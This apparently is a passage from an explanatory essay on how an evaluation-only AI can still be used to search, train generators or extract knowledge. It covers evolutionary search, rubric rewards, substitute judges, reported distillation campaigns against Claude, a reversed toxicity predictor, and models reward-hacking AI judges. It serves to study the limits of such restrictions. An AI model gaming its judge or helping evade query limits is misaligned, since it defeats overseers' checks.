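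The gap almost disappeared on trivia, where the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5 per cent of questions correctly and filtering its answers changed that score by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues reason that a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. Lu and colleagues similarly found that evaluators helped more with school mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT than with general knowledge or specialist science. Evaluators also helped less with matrix multiplication, where the models had no shortcut for checking the product.

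A model may gain nothing from checking its own answers, even when the task is easy to check in theory. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models 288 puzzles on 4 × 4 grids. The model with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1 per cent, and using its own verdicts to filter its answers didn't help, apparently because it couldn't carry out even this easy check. The model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 per cent, and filtering raised this by 17 points, to about 26 per cent.

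Facts vary more than the trivia result suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could answer the corresponding question, so for a time they could verify a fact well above chance but almost never produce it. Enough further training usually closed the gap, but later training on unrelated facts reopened it because the models' recall declined faster than their recognition.

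Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models showed the same stages on these real events, depending on how much had been written about each one. They could neither recall nor recognise the answer for obscure events, could only recognise it for better-known ones, and could do both for the best-covered ones.

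Song and colleagues filtered a model's own guesses, which seldom include a fact the model can't recall. Davidson and colleagues instead supplied the right answer for the model to accept or reject, as a user with a list of possibilities would. So a model that fails to name a hazardous ingredient when testers ask might still be able to pick it from a list of fifty. When a model can recognize a fact but not recall it, forbidding the model to write withholds nothing, and its verdicts still reveal the fact.

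### Evolutionary search

Best-of-N throws away every draft but one. A loop that builds on its better drafts can succeed even when p is hopelessly small, provided that the evaluator gives partial credit. Suppose that, in the 12-letter puzzle, a program changes one random letter at a time and keeps the change only if the number of right letters rises. With k letters right, a random change helps with probability (12 − k)/300, because it must hit one of the 12 − k wrong positions and choose the right one of 25 alternatives. Even the last step has a 1 in 300 chance. Starting from a string with no letters right, the program finishes after about 930 drafts on average, without any plan. (For reasoning, *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned step-by-step evaluator can amplify a weak generator exponentially.)

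Random letter changes work badly on computer programs, because most of them just break the code. A language model makes more sensible changes. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, combines such a model with an exact scoring program:

1. The researchers write a program that scores any candidate solution, and a simple first attempt at solving the problem.
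2. The system takes two programs from its store, favouring high scores, and shows them to the language model in order of score.
3. The model writes a new version that continues the sequence.
4. The system runs the new program. It discards the program if it takes too long or produces an invalid result, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The cycle repeats, and the researchers can take out the best program at any time.

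The store consists of several separate populations, or *islands*. From time to time the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. This keeps the drafts varied, so the search is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are collections of points, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions there are about 3<sup>1600</sup> possibilities to search, yet FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It used about a million samples from Codey, a model that the researchers had chosen for speed over quality and that could not have reached this result alone. They report that the exact choice of model made little difference as long as it had trained on enough code.

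Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more powerful system of the same kind, which evolves whole collections of code. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20 per cent. It also found the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms the system had optimised were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

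Other researchers have since built on the approach. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open version of it to improve estimates of how many ones a table of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (November 2026), Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush described teams of AI agents that improve quantum algorithms for work on fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents used Gemini 4 and made some operations up to 290 times more efficient, with correctness proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

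Much simpler searches can do nearly as well as an evolutionary loop. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Plain best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, on four of them. A second method did so on six by showing the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the high-scoring ones. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts may be partly due to chance.

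Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* how much luck can affect a search's results. They ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 steps per run. On one task, the method that ranked last after a single run ranked first when each method kept the best of its 40 runs. The best way to divide a budget between runs also depended on the method. With a tenth of the full budget on a scheduling task, one method did best with four runs of 196 steps, and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. A tester who runs a search only once can therefore overestimate how strong a restriction is.

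All these systems use exact programs or proof checkers as judges, which are reliable apart from occasional loopholes, such as the flaw in the scoring program that produced one record score in Oved and colleagues' runs. The results show what search can achieve when the judgments are reliable, and a critic's opinion of a grant proposal is not. The researchers also had an advantage over someone querying an AI critic when the score was a known formula, as in Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems. The model could write a program that adjusted thousands of numbers against the formula by itself, whereas with an AI critic every adjustment would require a query.

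### What the user brings

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that adding search code to an evaluator makes a generator. How well that generator works depends heavily on the person who sets up the search.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a problem about packing circles into a square, three times with a prompt full of expert hints and three times with a minimal prompt. It reached the best bound in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them. On another problem, every search method they tried lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. The expert reformulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as search alone had.

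Writing the evaluator also takes skill. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's users typically supply their own. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluation-only AI that can already judge drafts well would save a less skilled user much of this work.

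The same evaluator can affect different users very differently, as the chemist's synthesis shows. Suppose a chemist can make at most five laboratory attempts. Without an evaluator, the chemist tries five plans. With an accurate one, the chemist can screen plans first and take only an approved one to the laboratory. The table gives the chance of ending up with a working synthesis.

| Plans that would work | Five attempts, no evaluator | 20 queries | 10,000 queries |
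|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 1% |

The evaluator makes the greatest difference to users who occasionally produce a workable plan but can't tell which one it is. An expert whose plans work half the time hardly needs it, and a beginner whose plans work one time in a million gets little from it even with 10,000 queries, unless it also gives partial credit.

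The evaluator's share of the finished work varies in the same way, from about one bit for the expert to about ten bits for the user whose plans work one time in a thousand. The expert can fairly call the synthesis their own. The evaluator contributed more to the other user's result, but the plan itself still came from that user or, quite possibly, from a separate open model the user was running.

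The evaluator's developer doesn't control that open model. If a new release raises a user's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the chance of success within 20 queries rises from 2 to 88 per cent, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Free tools for running the search are improving too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open framework that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and gets strong results with openly available models. A developer who tests a restriction against this year's open generators therefore has to repeat the test when better ones appear. Eventually the generators may become good enough that users succeed without the evaluator, and restricting it to verdicts would then no longer protect anything.

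## Using the evaluator's judgements to train a generator

A user who searches makes up for a low success rate per draft by trying many drafts, and has to start again with every new piece of work. An applicant who needs 20 queries to improve one grant proposal will probably need about 20 more for the next. But the evaluator's judgements can also serve as training data. With enough of them, a program can raise the success rate itself by adjusting a language model until it often writes good drafts at the first attempt, and the user no longer needs the evaluator.

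If training takes 500 queries and searching for a good proposal takes 20, training saves queries only when the user needs more than 25 proposals. Good drafts must also share patterns that a model can learn, as proposals, essays and computer programs do. If the evaluator in the letter puzzle used a new random string every day, a model trained on the earlier strings would guess the next one no better than chance.

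### The origin of AI feedback

Companies that build language models have long trained them on judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced part of this human work with AI judgements. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a language model use them to compare answers. They trained a fairly harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

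The comparisons didn't reward the assistant directly. The researchers first fitted a *preference model*, which gives each answer x a numerical score r(x). In the usual version, the chance that answer a beats answer b is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>)

An answer that leads by one point should therefore win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by two points should win 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. The assistant then trained on those scores.

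Anthropic owned both the judge and the assistant, but an outsider can use the same method, because it requires only the judge's answers. It differs from the usual form of *distillation*, in which a weaker "student" model learns to imitate text written by a stronger "teacher". An evaluation-only restriction blocks imitation, since the evaluator writes nothing to imitate. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts imitation with training on feedback about the student's own drafts. (The feedback in that paper still draws on answers the teacher has written, so an evaluation-only AI couldn't supply it in the same form.)

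### Training on live scores

The more direct route sends every draft written during training to the evaluator:

1. Choose a set of tasks, each with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good draft should meet.
2. Have the model in training write several drafts for one task.
3. Ask the evaluator which criteria each draft meets.
4. Add up the weights of those criteria to get the draft's reward.
5. Adjust the model so that drafts with high rewards become more likely and drafts with low rewards less likely.
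6. Repeat with other tasks.

The evaluator only needs to output yes or no. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the standard rule, which gives a draft a criterion's weight if the evaluator outputs "true" and zero if it outputs "false".

The fifth step often uses *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which compares each draft only with the others for the same task. Suppose four drafts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training makes the last draft more likely and the first less likely, while the middle two have no effect. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

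A single pass/fail verdict per draft is therefore a poor reward for a weak model. If one draft in 1,000 passes and the model writes eight per task, more than 99 per cent of these sets of eight contain only failures. A rubric helps because it separates bad drafts from worse ones, as counting correct letters did for guesses in the puzzle.

*Autorubric* (2026) used about 95,000 yes-or-no judgements to train a model with 4 billion parameters. Training ran for 50 steps, with 32 tasks per step and eight drafts per task, so the judge assessed 12,800 drafts, using an average of 7.4 criteria per task. The judging cost about $12 in total.

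The benefit was uncertain. The average rubric score during training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the tasks to 0.825 in the third, then declined. When a different AI judge scored new drafts from the original model and the step-25 model, the later model scored only 0.023 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The model may have learned to score well with the judge used in training more than it learned to write better.

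*RubricArmor* (2026) gives stronger evidence that such rewards work. Its researchers had language models write rubrics for 2,000 queries from real chatbot users, then trained three open models on the resulting scores. All three improved on two benchmarks with every rubric-writing method tested. Both benchmarks also rely on AI judges, so they don't show how much people would prefer the new answers. But a user evidently doesn't need to write the marking criteria by hand.

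### Training against a substitute evaluator

In the other route, the user collects the original evaluator's judgements on a modest number of drafts, fits a *substitute evaluator* to predict them, and trains the generator on the substitute's scores. Training can then use any number of drafts without querying the original again.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the original evaluator. GPT-4o judged 500 answers to science questions against their rubrics, producing 3,766 yes-or-no verdicts for about $2.43. The researchers then gave each question, answer and criterion to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and recorded its internal activations. They trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdict from a weighted sum of these activations, leaving Qwen3-1.7B unchanged.

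This substitute supplied the rewards for training a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,600 science questions. It scored 25,600 drafts over 800 steps, with eight questions per step and four drafts per question. Scoring them with GPT-4o would have cost about $124 at the same price per draft.

The model's rubric score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643 on 100 questions kept out of training. Members of the research team, who did not know which model had written each answer, preferred the trained model's answer in 72 of 100 cases and the original's in six. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose much less, from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent.

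GPT-4o's 3,766 verdicts contain at most 3,766 bits, or 471 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of plain text, so the substitute can't have learned much science from them. Most of its knowledge must have come from the open models and the rubrics, which were already part of the question set. The verdicts probably taught it how GPT-4o applies a criterion. A user may therefore be able to copy an evaluator's standards from a few thousand verdicts but still be unable to copy expertise that no open model has.

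The task would be harder without written criteria. An evaluator that gave each draft one overall mark would have produced 500 marks instead of 3,766 separate verdicts, and the substitute would have had to infer what each mark was based on.

### What an imperfect substitute loses

A substitute that predicts the evaluator more accurately doesn't necessarily train a better generator. Xie and colleagues built substitutes from four sizes of Qwen3. The table shows each substitute's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers (1 is perfect) and the rubric score of the model trained with it. The agreement figures come from versions of the substitutes that were fitted to more data than the versions used to train the models.

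| Size of substitute | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The largest substitute agreed most closely with GPT-4o but trained the worst model. In the eight groups of drafts the researchers examined, it gave nearly the same reward to every draft in a group, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. However, each substitute had only one training run, so the differences between neighbouring scores may be due to chance.

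Users can't always discover such a problem without returning to the original evaluator. To compare the four models trained on substitutes, Xie and colleagues needed GPT-4o to score 100 answers from each. Choosing the best substitute took these 400 scored answers on top of the 500 used for fitting.

A substitute is also less reliable on unfamiliar drafts. Agreement fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the researchers added answers by two other language models to the test set. Training can cause the same problem by gradually changing how the generator writes. A user can send some of the new drafts to the original evaluator and refit the substitute, but this takes more queries. A substitute also does worse on a new subject. One fitted to science answers reached 0.718 on medical answers, compared with 0.782 for one fitted to medical answers.

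The original evaluator's mistakes also remain. In an audit of answers on general topics, a human judge agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9 per cent of decisions, weighted by importance, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as clarity and completeness. A generator trained on a substitute evaluator may learn to exploit the errors of both the substitute and the original.

### Claude as a reward model

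Some AI companies have reportedly used a competitor's model for this purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude. According to the paper, DeepSeek's targets included grading work against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

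Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign but didn't say how many included grading. The exchanges also covered reasoning tasks and the rewriting of politically sensitive answers. Together, the three campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called DeepSeek's use "actually quite small" for training a language model. That is a fair reason to doubt that DeepSeek copied much of Claude's knowledge, but grading can be useful on a smaller scale. If each exchange graded one draft, 150,000 exchanges could score every draft in nearly six training runs like that of Xie and colleagues, or supply 300 times as many judged drafts as their substitute needed. A large laboratory would probably need more, since it trains much larger models on a wider range of tasks.

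Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the laboratories "with high confidence" based on IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Its announcement describes this evidence but does not publish it.

Later replies to broader American accusations do not settle whether DeepSeek used Claude for grading. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that there was no evidence for the distillation claims about that model. In September, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

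That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleged that two other Chinese companies had used Claude in similar ways: Zhipu had it judge model outputs and score and filter training data, and Xiaomi had it judge the quality of some answers. Filtering is a simpler way to train on judgements, since a developer can discard the rejected drafts and train a model to imitate the rest. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days to Zhipu and over 400,000 in 20 days to Xiaomi, but these totals again cover several purposes.

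The reports suggest that developers value an AI's grades. But Anthropic alleges that these companies also collected text Claude wrote, so the reports can't show how much a company could achieve with grades alone.

### A toxicity predictor in reverse

An evaluator built to prevent harm can also guide a search towards it. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues described an experiment with drug-discovery software. One part generated molecules, and another predicted their toxicity so that the search would avoid harmful ones. The researchers reversed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity.

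*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, reports that the system produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity. King's College London, Lentzos's university, described the work in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) as a thought experiment that had turned into a computational proof.

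The reversal was easy because any score that ranks molecules by danger can be used to find either the safest or the most dangerous ones. A safety evaluator that returns detailed scores can therefore help a malicious user, even if its designers intended it only to warn people. A plain rejection helps the user less, because a draft may fail for many reasons unrelated to danger.

But the researchers never synthesised or tested any of the candidates. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, they showed how easily someone could redirect the search, not that the new molecules were toxic. Someone with the list would also still need the materials, equipment and skill to make them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that plenty of such weapons already exist. His remark weakens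 the case for alarm about new agents, but it doesn't affect the finding that a predictor can steer a generator in either direction.

The researchers also controlled the predictor, so they could reverse its scores and use it as often as they liked. An outsider with limited queries to an evaluation-only AI would first have to build a substitute for it.

### One generator for many users

A limit on each user's queries doesn't limit how many people benefit from the answers. If an operator allows each applicant 20 judgements, 25 applicants can pool theirs to get 500, the number of judged drafts in Xie and colleagues' experiment. If that is enough to train a useful proposal writer, they can share it with thousands of people who have never queried the evaluator. The operator would see only 25 people, all within their limits.

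One person might also pose as all 25. Anthropic reported that a single proxy network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At 20 judgements each, those accounts could collect 400,000. An operator worried about training therefore has to consider total judgements on similar tasks across all accounts, including those that appear unrelated.

Banning the accounts stops them from collecting more judgements, but it doesn't disable a generator already trained with the ones they collected. If the generator's developers release it openly, nobody can recall every copy. Anthropic similarly warns that once distilled models are released openly, their capabilities can spread beyond any single government's control.

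The trained generator may still become outdated or fail on unfamiliar work. If a funder changes its priorities, a model trained on last year's judgements will keep writing proposals for the old ones until somebody collects new judgements. A chemist with one unusual synthesis may find that no existing generator covers it, and training one for a single plan would usually take more queries than searching for the plan directly.

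## What repeated search finds when the evaluator is wrong

So far, the chemist has mostly searched with an evaluator that never approves a bad plan. Real evaluators approve some, and repeated search gives them many chances to do it. If an evaluator accepts 2 per cent of bad plans and a user submits 100 plans, all of them bad, the probability of at least one approval is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 per cent.

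### How often an accepted draft is good

Let p again be the base success rate. Let t be the chance that the evaluator accepts a good draft, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. Out of a large number of drafts, a share pt are good and pass, while a share (1 − p)f are bad and pass anyway. The share of accepted drafts that are good is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table uses t = 0.95 and f = 0.02, which would be very accurate for a critic of research plans.

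| Base success rate | Accepted drafts that are good | Average queries to the first acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 48 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |

The evaluator's errors matter most on tasks where the user needs the most help. An expert whose plans work half the time can trust an approval almost completely, but a beginner whose plans work one time in 10,000 will get an approval after about 50 queries, and that approval will be wrong 199 times out of 200. The beginner can't tell from the number of queries that the approval is unreliable, because a user whose plans are ten times better needs almost as many.

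Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is good by t/f, which is 47.5 here, and writing more drafts doesn't change that factor. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success for a user who writes N drafts and picks one at random from those accepted. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a draft is accepted, the user ends up with a good one with probability

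(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at the share in the table. When p is 1 in 100, 100 drafts give a 31 per cent chance of success and 10,000 drafts give 32 per cent. A perfect evaluator would raise these chances to 63 per cent and almost 100 per cent. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a related result, in which the loss depends jointly on the generator's coverage and the evaluator's errors.

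In a long search, wrongly rejecting good drafts does less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. If 1 draft in 100 is good, raising the acceptance rate for good drafts (t) from 95 to 100 per cent increases the share of good drafts among those accepted only from 32 to 34 per cent. Halving the acceptance rate for bad drafts (f) instead increases that share to 49 per cent. False rejections matter more when the user can't try again. In one of Iyengar's data sets, which came from a program that repairs software, an AI judge rejected so many correct repairs that using it to filter single attempts cut the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent.

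AI judges can be far less accurate than the one in the table. Iyengar analysed eight AI judges' verdicts on a Llama model's answers to competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93 per cent of right answers and 51 per cent of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8. At a base success rate of 1 in 100, fewer than 2 per cent of the answers accepted at those rates would be right.

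### Why later acceptances are less reliable

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on programming tasks. Language models wrote programs until one passed the small set of tests supplied with the task, and a much larger set then checked whether that program was correct. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the small set were wrong.

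Stroebl and colleagues also found that a program accepted after many rejections is more likely to be wrong than one accepted at once. Each attempt is independent of the others, but the user usually doesn't know how hard the task is, and every rejection is evidence that it is hard. They illustrate this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. About 58 per cent of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87 per cent of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13 per cent of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore correct 84 per cent of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the second attempt, this falls to 58 per cent, and on the third to 42 per cent. With further attempts it approaches 37 per cent, because almost all the tasks still without an accepted program are hard.

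A user who would be harmed by a wrong draft should therefore stop early, even if queries are free. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was set high enough, it was best not to try at all. For some models, though, the share of wrong acceptances rose only slowly with more attempts, and all the experiments involved programming.

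Short tests, like the AI judges described earlier, miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's. Iyengar found that 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed such tests, compared with 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more likely to be correct, because it wrote far fewer wrong programs.

Some tasks are beyond a user's tools, so any draft the evaluator accepts is wrong. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) compares a loop that stops at the first favourable score to *p-hacking*, in which a researcher repeats an analysis until chance produces a significant result. Cho and Sun prove that if the risk of a misleading score never falls below some fixed level above zero, such a loop is certain to approve a bad draft eventually.

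Their remedy uses a collection of bad drafts that scored well on earlier tasks:

1. Compare each new score with the scores in the collection, and record how unusual it would be for a failure.
2. Combine this evidence over the rounds, using a rule whose total doesn't tend to grow when the task is impossible.
3. Release a draft only when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk. For a 5 per cent risk, the total must reach 20.

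This keeps the chance of ever releasing a draft on an impossible task at or below α, as long as new failures don't tend to score better than those in the collection. But the user needs some other way to check which earlier drafts were bad.

### Over-optimisation

A user can stop at the first pass from a pass/fail evaluator, but when the evaluator gives a score, the user can always look for a higher one. The evaluator reports a *proxy score*, but the user cares about *true quality*, meaning what a full inspection would find. *Over-optimisation* is search that keeps raising the proxy score after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

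Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying people to judge thousands of answers. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which answer it would score higher. They then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly and had the gold model score those answers too.

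To compare searches of different lengths, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the selected drafts differ, as a group, from the generator's ordinary drafts. For best-of-N it is

log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 drafts and 8.2 nats for the best of 10,000. Multiplying the number of drafts by 100 slightly more than doubles the divergence.

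Let d be the square root of this divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed the curve

d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's flaws pull it down later. (This α has nothing to do with Cho and Sun's risk limit.) The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α<sup>2</sup>/(4β). At twice that d, the selected drafts are no better than the first one the generator wrote. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

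| Drafts written | Divergence in nats | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The quality of the chosen draft peaks at about 147 drafts. A user who writes 10,000 ends up with a slightly worse draft than one who stops at ten, but it has a higher score. Gao and colleagues proposed their formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better results.

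Random errors alone don't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed and equally variable. Half of any rise in the score is then real, no matter how long the search continues. The score exaggerates the improvement, but the drafts keep getting better. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring drafts. For example, a grant critic that always gives extra marks for confident claims, rather than occasionally adding one by accident, will lead a search towards proposals full of such claims, whether or not the evidence supports them.

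The highest-scoring drafts can therefore be worse than a typical accepted draft. Iyengar compared picking the answer with the highest combined score from many evaluators to picking any answer that one AI judge accepted. On competition mathematics, the top-scoring answer was right 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for accepted answers. On difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for accepted answers.

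How far a search can usefully go also depends on how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a proxy trained on M comparisons and a search limited to K nats. Assuming that the true qualities of drafts are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

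√min(log M, K)

Searching much beyond log M nats therefore brings no benefit. As a rough guide, searching with a substitute evaluator trained on 500 relevant comparisons would be worthwhile up to about 6 nats, or the best of roughly 1,400 drafts. More training data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 requests. The best gain for each proxy followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so that result alone doesn't establish the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar over-optimisation curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a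 separately trained proxy.

### Revising a draft to please the critic

The same problem can appear when an author revises one draft in response to written criticism. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 criticised and scored each essay and another revised it. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays separately, using the same marking scheme.

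The AI judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was clear when the author and the judge were given the same earlier drafts and comments, but not when one was given more of them than the other. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, given only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. With GPT-4 in both roles, the human scores rose in the later rounds and the gap was smaller. These models are now old, and the study used the same model as author and judge, so it is weak evidence about a person revising with a current critic.

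Scientific papers are more like the grant proposal. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers judged papers that a language model had revised in response to earlier AI reviews. After one revision, the average score of previously rejected human-written papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02. After five cycles of revision and review, only 5 per cent of the human-written papers had still not been accepted. The papers may have improved that much, but we can't tell from the AI reviewers' own scores.

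A different reviewer can help check whether higher scores reflect better papers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a program that revised papers in response to an AI reviewer, whose average score for them rose from 5.37 to 6.53. A separate AI reviewer that gave the program no feedback also scored the revised papers higher. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the revisions made "genuine gains in paper quality". Some of the gains may well be real, since the program could run new experiments as well as rewrite text.

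Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model to produce answers to school mathematics problems that it would accept as correct. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent, which Zhou had deliberately kept low by limiting the model's reasoning. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers.

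The effect also occurs without training. Zhou also had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 tasks and kept the one its judge preferred. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program and by 59 points with 16. The share of selected programs that were correct rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

Asking for more opinions on the same draft has the same weakness. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong mathematics answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict brought no overall benefit on the mathematics problems. On the science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. Users can't tell from the verdicts alone how much the judges' mistakes overlap.

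### Judges that solve the task first

One defence is *commit-first judging*, in which the evaluator writes its own answer before comparing it with the user's. Zhou tested this on a judge with 4 billion parameters. The judge accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when instructed to recalculate the answer with the user's already in view, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first.

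A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The method therefore suits evaluators that can solve the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

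Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested both kinds of judging in a full search loop with more recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 judged them through G-Eval, a publicly available judging tool, set up as its documentation recommends:

1. Sonnet 5 writes eight programs.
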